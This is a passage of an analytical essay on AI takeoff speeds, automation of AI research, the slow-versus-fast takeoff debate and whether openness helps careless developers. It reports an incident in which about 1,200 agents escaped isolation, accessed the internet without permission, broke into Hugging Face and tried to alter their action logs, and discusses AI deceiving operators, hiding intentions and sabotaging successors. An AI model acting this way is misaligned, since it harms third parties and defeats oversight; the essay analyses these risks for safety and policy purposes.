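The result depends heavily on the returns to research, which correspond roughly to r. With r at 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' worked case, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 11% a point. With r at 1.9 it would be about 8%, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. The comparison is loose, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort, whereas Chan and colleagues count only labour. Even so, two groups that agree about how much AI helps researchers today could disagree about whether an explosion has begun if they assume different returns to research.

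The interval also depends on how completely AI has replaced human researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that after full automation, a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to effective research labour. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that a 1% improvement in algorithms now adds only about 0.6% to research effort. In both models, automating more tasks would strengthen the loop even if research became no easier.

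In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider technological progress as a whole and expect a century's worth in less than a decade. They include growth in computing power, which Chan and colleagues hold fixed. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms provide about a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and enhancements after training perhaps another threefold. Together these amount to more than a 30-fold increase each year. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the total research effort that AI can supply is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. A century of technology in a decade is also a tenfold acceleration, but it is an average that includes fields that depend on slow experiments, so AI itself could improve much faster.

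The acceleration may also stay confined to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow version in which AI gets rapidly better at programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answers, but improves less at other work. The economy might then show little sign of what was happening inside AI companies. This would give people more time to prepare for the effects on most jobs, but not for the effects on computer security.

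### How far automation has got

AI companies already publish some measures of automated research. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and put its share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits to more than 80%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1% or less at the start.

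These figures don't translate directly into faster progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. Code may also be a minor part of what makes a new model good. In a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

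METR has since tried to measure the change in pace from inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they had access to internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

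The main evidence for a doubling in the pace of improvement is test scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, which would exaggerate their recent improvement, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The evidence for a doubling therefore comes mainly from one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026)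 examines the wider trend.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than the feedback loop. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

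METR's evidence has serious limits. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised an analysis by Anthropic in the following weeks. METR also warns that the tests cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

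Staff polls suggest a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of a 15% productivity gain per index point, this doubling would show a self-sustaining loop if the new model were less than about five points better than Mythos 5. But the answers came from informal Slack polls, and Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence. Even if the answers are accurate, research may speed up by less than 12 times, because employees may still have to wait for training runs.

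The METR study doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. That would require progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing power and staff, and METR did not observe a company in that position. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

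Even a doubled pace of progress makes delays matter more. A developer moving twice as fast would improve its AI as much during Kokotajlo's three to nine months of secrecy as it previously would have in six to eighteen.

The time left before a tenfold pace depends mainly on when full automation arrives. Chan and colleagues note that in some tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, and OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If full automation came in mid-2028 and the tenfold pace followed 17 months later, as in the worked case, that pace would arrive in late 2029, about three years after METR's report. A law that takes 27 months to prepare and put into force could be ready by then if legislators started now. If they waited for full automation, it would be ten months late. But the projects in those extrapolations are only part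 of AI research, so full automation could take much longer.

### Whether people can still follow AI research

People may lose track of AI research well before progress is ten times as fast, which would end the usable interval early. Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's September 2026 safety report on GPT-6 Astra. They add that researchers still have no reliable way to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. People can't read everything that an AI workforce of millions writes, so they would need such a method long before full automation.

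An incident in July 2026 shows how supervision can fail while people still run the research. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents computer-security tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. Instead, the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Investigators later worked out much of what had happened, so people had not permanently lost track of the agents. But a developer can stop harmful behaviour only if it notices in time, and here people understood the attack only afterwards.

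Automation could make such failures harder to detect. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves have fewer chances to notice mistakes and may gradually lose the skill to recognise them. Chan and colleagues also warn that an AI system with aims of its own could sabotage the training of its successors. If developers relied on those successors to check later research, they might never discover the sabotage.

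Outsiders will probably lose track sooner than the developer's staff. METR and Anthropic researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and the public could not examine it. The assessment took 11 weeks. If Anthropic were progressing ten times as fast as it is today, it would make more than two years' worth of progress at today's pace in that time.

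## The reply from slow takeoff

Most of the calculations of how long the usable interval could last start once AI does all of AI research. Paul Christiano's reply to the fear of a hard takeoff concerns the years before that. In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that weaker AI systems would transform the world before anyone built the strongest ones. If so, people could use powerful AI, see what goes wrong and respond while they are still in charge. In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement is mostly about this earlier period. He thought supporters of the fast view must believe that some factor makes weaker AI far less useful than he expected.

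### Slightly worse versions come first

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He thought AI would raise economic growth to perhaps 50% a year before it could raise it to 100%, and that the two would probably be years apart.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will finish it first. He also argues that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to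 train one that merely transformed it, and would have earned six months of enormous profits.

He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, so the feedback loop should strengthen gradually. If general intelligence is very useful, developers will want it as early as possible, even in a slow or expensive system, so the first general AI would be weak.

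Christiano also had to explain why people are so much more capable than chimpanzees, since Scott Alexander had inferred from evolution that AI would make a similar jump. He argued that natural selection hardly rewarded chimpanzees for skill at technology or science. Simple changes might have made them much better at both while having little effect on what selection did reward. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. Richard Ngo quotes this argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, where he calls it the changing selection pressures argument and regrets that so few people had examined it.

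The argument weakens the evolutionary evidence for a jump, but it doesn't show that AI will improve without one. Developers can also overlook simple changes, especially if a change helps only in combination with others that nobody has tried.

### Thresholds and hidden insights

Christiano took up one side of an older debate. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the 2008 argument about takeoff between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected a gradual process like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention makes the next possible over decades or centuries, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. He didn't deny that an economy based on AI would grow faster. In a passage quoted in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, he says the issue is how fast one AI system would grow across a broad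 range of tasks compared with the rest of the world. This comparison matters more to supporters of access than the growth of the whole economy, because access can't balance power if one system outgrows all the others.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section, then discussed it live with him (transcript: *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*). Yudkowsky accepts that precursors always exist, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything close to 95% of the effect. He says chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain but less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment. He adds that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

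He gives an example of a threshold that bears directly on warnings. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it. If its abilities then improved slightly, so that it could hide everything, it could act without being caught, and its behaviour would change completely.

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear chain reaction to make a similar point about self-improvement. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, but grows if each produces 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the shrinking reaction has almost no neutrons left, while the growing one has about 22,000 times as many as it started with. Models of AI research have a comparable threshold at r = 1. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great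 at it.

The chain reaction shows that a small change can alter the final outcome, but not how quickly. If each neutron leads to an average of 1.001 neutrons in the next generation, doubling takes almost 700 generations. A reactor gets through them quickly because each lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a new generation of AI models currently takes months. For a takeoff within weeks, AI research would have to move far past the threshold, or generations would have to become much shorter.

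Yudkowsky also thinks the human brain shows that some designs generalise very widely. Natural selection added relatively few genes to something like a chimpanzee, and the result was an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants. He thinks an AI developer could come across a similar design and then make it far more capable by adding chips. Christiano replied in his essay that AI progress has depended relatively little on single key insights. But he didn't rule out a jump, and Alexander reports that Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

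### Jumps in the historical record

Christiano asked supporters of the fast view for historical examples. Yudkowsky named fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and two DeepMind systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano had already called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule. They are an exception partly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

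AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One possible case falls between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when farming began to spread. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would clearly be unusual.

The group also studied individual technologies. Katja Grace reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that they had found ten events that clearly put a technology more than 100 years ahead of its previous trend, and 53 others with smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. The study included many cases because someone had suggested them as likely jumps, so the counts don't measure how often technology in general advances this way. The results do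 show that large jumps happen, and they give some support to Christiano's view that a jump needs a special explanation.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) turns the gradual view into a quantitative model. It measures progress by effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe how this speeds up further progress. Automation earns money, which attracts more investment, and speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper.

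Such a process can be smooth and still take only a few years. Suppose an AI that can do every job needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that can do a fifth of them. Effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year through the combined growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, closing the gap would take about three and a half years. If AI raised the growth rate to 100-fold a year, it would take two years.

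Davidson's own estimate is a takeoff of about three years, so a law that takes 27 months would be finished about nine months before the takeoff ends. But if nobody recognises the takeoff until a year after it starts, the law would be about three months late.

Davidson has since paid more attention to a software-driven explosion, the subject of his 2025 report with Daniel Eth. If such an explosion is possible, progress wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories, and the 2023 estimate may be too long.

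### What a slow takeoff would give users

The reply to Alexander's objection is that a slow takeoff would give people enough time with capable but still manageable systems to find faults, and developers could use what they learned in the next version. OpenAI later cited a similar view of continuous progress as a reason to release its systems in steps.

Slow takeoff could also leave more actors with powerful AI. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a developer late in the takeoff would compete with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars in research. He thought sudden leads were more likely in fields where few people had spent much money, as with computer Go before DeepMind's large investment. In a crowded industry, one developer would find it harder to get far ahead, though the "many actors" might still be a few large companies and not the public.

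Finally, weaker systems could serve as a warning. Christiano expected AI to transform the world so visibly that policy-makers would have time to understand it and respond. But he added that this would take only a few years and that people could easily fail if they didn't prepare.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would respond well to the warnings. He points to COVID, which arrived in fairly predictable waves while regulators kept to their slow pace and rich countries stopped building vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. He also thinks people could misread the warnings. If an AI begins to avoid actions that its operators would object to, they may conclude that it has learned to behave well, when it has only learned which actions they notice.

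Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which events should trigger action. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI progresses quickly, and want monitoring that can detect sudden jumps. Anthropic's figure for work that Claude "leads" is 26%, which is below the second trigger, but it was 1% in March 2026. An annual review could have missed most of that rise.

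### Smooth growth in a short time

A takeoff can meet Christiano's definition of slow and still leave very little time. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. The table shows the calculation, assuming that human output grows by 3% a year.

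| Year | AI's share of world output at the start | Growth of world output during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 11% | 24% |
| 4 | 26% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | Just over 100% |

Output more than doubles over the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But most of the growth in the first four years comes in the fourth. The first year would look like a very good year for the economy. If legislators waited for the third year's figures before starting on a law that takes two years, the law would come into force at the end of the fifth year, after world output had roughly tripled over the fourth and fifth years.

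In Christiano's picture, the final stage is also fast. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. It might then take six months to double the speed again, then three, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, three more doublings would take ten and a half months and make research 16 times as fast as it was without AI. METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before doesn't show that this process has started, because Christiano meant the entire field.

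Christiano also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. They would get the whole effect at once. A temporary ban on such use could therefore make the later takeoff steeper if AI kept improving in the meantime.

### Steady indices and jumping tests

Recent measurements of AI's overall ability fit the gradual view fairly well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score was about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the rise between the last two scores works out to about 16 a year. Progress on the index sped up in the spring of 2024 but has stayed close to the new trend since.

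Scores on a single test can change much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%. The foundation reported 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. The same day as the 63% result, Astra scored 99.9% in a different setup that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model works with. The score therefore depends partly on the software around the model.

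Steady improvement can produce jumps like this when a task has many steps. If a task needs 20 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, require many successful steps. Testers could find one model nearly useless for such a task and its successor reliable at it, even though the overall index had risen by only a few points. A smooth index is therefore weak evidence that warnings about a particular danger will come early.

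The economy has changed much less than the models have. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

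Slow adoption fits Yudkowsky's prediction better than Christiano's. Yudkowsky expected laws and institutions to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day during the pandemic, so an AI that did it in an hour would have saved almost no time. He also expected research prototypes to be well ahead of the products on sale.

If very powerful AI came soon, this slow start could make takeoff fast by Christiano's definition. Suppose world output first doubles within one year in 2030. For takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double over the four years from 2026 through 2029, at the latest. If it grew by 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. A later one-year doubling would leave more time for a slow takeoff.

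Access could still be useful in that case. AI models could improve steadily, and people could study each one, without using them enough to double world output. But people would have to learn from the models directly, because they would see little warning in the economic figures.

### The dilemma for fast takeoff

Hendrik Luuk, of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, gives a different reason to doubt a hard takeoff in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026). He argues that fast-takeoff scenarios need intelligence to give a large advantage within a short time. These are hard to combine because intelligence helps most when nearly all possible solutions fail, and in the physical world even the promising ones take time to test.

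In his model, an agent with intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction q of all hypotheses would work, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)q.

Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and a regular one a β of 0.1. If half of all hypotheses work, their chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. If 1% work, it is about 8.3 times as fast. With these values of β, it can never be more than 0.9/0.1, or nine, times as fast.

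Luuk then ran 3,000 simulations in which agents had to confirm some hypotheses before they could test others. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. In some runs, important steps also required an approval that took much longer than an ordinary test. The table shows the average time each agent needed to make all the progress it could.

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
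|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no approvals | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no approvals | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The implications for takeoff depend on how long one unit of time is. If it is a day, the superintelligent agent needs about 2.7 years in the physical setting without approvals. If it is an hour, a physical test takes about four days and the agent finishes in 41 days, well within a hard takeoff. The limit of nine also follows from the chosen values of β. Luuk found that the superintelligent agent was about 55 times as fast as an agent with a β of 0.009 in both settings without approvals.

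A more serious limit is that the model's superintelligent agent exists from the start and has a fixed β. Luuk says that confirming a hypothesis that opens up others is like self-improvement on a small scale, but the agent never gets better at choosing what to test. The model is therefore little help in estimating how quickly AI research could produce a superintelligence. It also leaves out competition between developers and the possibility that AI invents faster ways to experiment. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception to the dilemma, and AI research is largely digital.

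The results for approvals are more useful for the question of access. In the digital setting, approvals made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long, because the superintelligent agent lost so little time to anything else. Luuk recommends requiring several people, or a physical key, to authorise the most consequential actions. Such rules could lengthen the usable interval even if AI research itself moved very fast, as long as the AI could not get around them.

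### Time without control

Even a long interval helps only if people can control the systems they use. Alexander made this a separate condition, and Yudkowsky disagrees with Christiano most strongly about it. Yudkowsky grants that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before a much stronger AI appears. He thinks everyone would still die, because no one would learn in those six months how to control the stronger system.

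Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions doesn't settle whether experience with weaker models will help developers control stronger ones. Developers can improve their control methods step by step if methods that work on one model also work on a slightly stronger one. But if those methods stop working once an AI can reliably deceive its operators, experience with earlier models could make people too confident.

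*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall but isn't safer in every respect. There would be a larger number of powerful systems, so more people could lose control of one. If each of ten developers independently had a 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. The early failures might be small enough to repair, though, and people with comparable systems could help contain them.

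## Whether open sharing helps the least careful developer

The more developers build powerful AI, the more likely it is that at least one loses control of it, even if all of them are equally careful. Scott Alexander's 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex describes a worse case, in which some developers take no care and the careful ones publish their work. Open sharing would then do harm in a hard takeoff, rather than just come too late to help.

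### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander imagines a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his system until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first. Because he skips years of testing, he would win any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good.

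Open publication removes this advantage. Dr. Good's team may discover the principles of AI and hold off building a superintelligence until they have done the safety work. But if they have put their results on the internet, Dr. Amoral can download and run them on his supercomputer. The most careless person in the world then sets the pace of AI research, because everyone has access to the best existing design and he will be the first to use it.

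Alexander compares open sharing to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from Model T parts, and that would blow up a hemisphere if the builder made a mistake. In his story, the bomb's inventors send the instructions because they worry that one country will monopolise uranium. Nobody gets a monopoly, but within a week people have destroyed both hemispheres.

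A fast takeoff also makes Dr. Good's testing more important. He can't assume that an AI that behaves well when it is as smart as a cow will still behave well when superhuman, so he has to study the weak system carefully before he improves it. If he publishes at that stage, Dr. Amoral can start the takeoff while Dr. Good is still testing.

The story depends on the assumptions that precautions take a lot of time, that published work is all a careless developer lacks, and that one failure is enough to ruin everyone's future. A slow takeoff weakens the last assumption, since people might contain an early failure. The circumstances behind the second assumption have changed most since 2015.

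### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent wrote to Elon Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's other leaders, and Ilya Sutskever replied. The full exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Sutskever accepted the essay's warning if takeoff is hard and building AI safely takes more work than building it carelessly. Sharing everything would then help someone unscrupulous who had an "overwhelming amount of hardware". For this reason, he wanted OpenAI to become less open over time, and Musk agreed within five minutes. Sutskever did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was.

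He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI left out this remark when it quoted the email in the main text of its March 2024 post. The remark suggests that OpenAI's early openness was partly a way to attract staff. Bostrom explains that openness attracts talented researchers, especially young ones, because they want to publish to build their reputations.

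The idea of limiting releases predated the email. In November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016, Greg Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a Wired fact checker that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might later hold back a potentially dangerous technology. Musk also approved this answer.

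At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned Musk about his one-word reply. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Savitt also asked whether Musk's company xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model. "No, but it will," Musk answered. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so its verdict did not depend on whether OpenAI had been right to become less open.

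### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled this kind of race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

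A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. This costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

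s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this value is above 1.

If μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, each chooses s = 2/5 = 0.4, so the risk is 60%.

The result changes when teams know more. If every team knows every other team's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. If the leader chose any more safety, the second team could benefit from dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70% risk of disaster. The table gives the overall risk for μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

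| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more information usually increase the risk in this model. But when teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, so if capability varies widely, adding teams makes it less likely that a risk-taker wins. For example, with a capability range (μ) of 10 and enmity (e) of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. More information can also reduce the risk. If μ and e are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

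Sharing research could affect all of these quantities. It lets more teams compete, which raises n, and brings their capabilities closer together, which lowers μ. With two teams, full enmity and no information, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from zero to 50%. The teams' overall capability doesn't matter in the model, since only the differences between them decide who wins.

But Armstrong and colleagues also list shared discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would lower the enmity between teams (e). In their model, if each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 33% to 44%, even if sharing also halves enmity from 1 to 0.5. Enmity would have to fall to about 0.38 to keep the risk at 33%.

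Every team in the model dislikes a disaster equally and would be careful if it had no rivals, so none of them is a Dr. Amoral. The model therefore supports the worry that competition can make ordinary developers reckless, which is different from Alexander's worry. It also assumes the first AI is so powerful that finishing second instead of first matters a great deal, which fits a hard takeoff much better than a slow one. The percentages depend on invented values of μ and e, so they can show the direction of an effect but not how large the actual danger is.

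### Why Bostrom separates early from late openness

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom reaches different conclusions for the near and the distant future. In the near term, he expects the economic benefits of openness to outweigh the harm, even after considering military uses, surveillance and lost jobs. Software and algorithms cost little to copy, so releasing them lets more people use the best current techniques.

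He is concerned about the last stage before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close behind the leader. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system is finished. It can pause to do this if it has a one-year lead, but if its lead is only one month, a rival, perhaps a less careful one, would overtake it, and it would lose any influence over what happens next. If many rivals are close, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards.

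A close race also rules out safety measures that make an AI less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader far ahead could accept the slower AI for a while and use the time to improve its methods or negotiate with others.

Openness also helps small groups catch up with large ones. In a footnote, Bostrom supposes that an AI requires several separate ideas and that every researcher has the same chance of finding each one. If a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding a given idea within some period, a team of ten has about a 63% chance, or 6.6 times as high. If a secret project needs five ideas, the team is 6.6^5, or about 13,000, times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If other people have already published four of them, the team's advantage falls to 6.6 times. A small careless group would then have a realistic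 chance of finishing first, provided that a lack of ideas is what holds it back.

Bostrom still supports some openness. Outside researchers may judge a system's safety with less bias than its developers, who can fool themselves about its safety more easily than about its abilities. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect a share of the benefits even when they lose the race. Most of what they publish while advanced AI is far off would have spread anyway by the final stage, so early openness need not make the end of the race more tightly contested.

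He also warns that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they are. Every developer can therefore cast itself as Dr. Good and its rivals as Dr. Amoral, and secrecy also protects its business. The same warning applies to Sutskever's argument.

### When the recipe is not enough

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because researchers lacked key ideas. He wrote that large computer clusters helped but mattered less. If he was right, publishing the ideas would give away most of what a rival needed. About a year later, OpenAI's leaders concluded that AGI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year.

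Alexander revised his objection for the same reason. In August 2026 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he and other critics of OpenAI's original plan had not known about the role of computing power and training. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could become a leading developer. He wrote that people can now use an open model "but not improve upon it".

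This is a little too strong, since Alexander says in the same post that anyone can retrain an open model to hack. But most people can't train a much stronger successor. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of a developer's computing goes into experiments, and knowing a rival's method doesn't remove the need for them. MiniMax and Zhipu can copy ideas from the leaders, but they still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

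High training costs reduce the number of people who could be Dr. Amoral. Suppose that any group able to build a dangerous AI has a 1% chance of being reckless enough to do it. The chance that at least one group does is 95% if there are 300 such groups and about 10% if there are ten. But the ten would be large companies and governments, which have the most to gain from winning. Sutskever's version of the argument was already about someone with overwhelming hardware, so high training costs weaken it much less than they weaken Alexander's.

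Alexander now also doubts that there is a Dr. Good to protect. He writes that nobody knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open models would not be ruining something the big companies had under control. He calls himself neutral about open weights but doesn't expect them to last.

### What could bring the danger back

Training costs protect against careless developers only while those costs stay high. At the recent rate of progress, better software halves the computing needed to train a given model about every 4.5 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or about 15 months, before it could train the leader's current model. Training might take another three months. By then the leader would have a newer model, unless it had paused to make its system safe. An 18-month lead is long enough for Bostrom's six-month pause, with a year left over.

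That calculation assumes that the smaller developer learns about every improvement in efficiency. Published research makes this easy. Secrecy would slow the smaller developer down, though perhaps not by much. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, compared with a rough guess of ten times as many for o1. But some improvements help most in very large training runs, so small developers benefit less from copying them.

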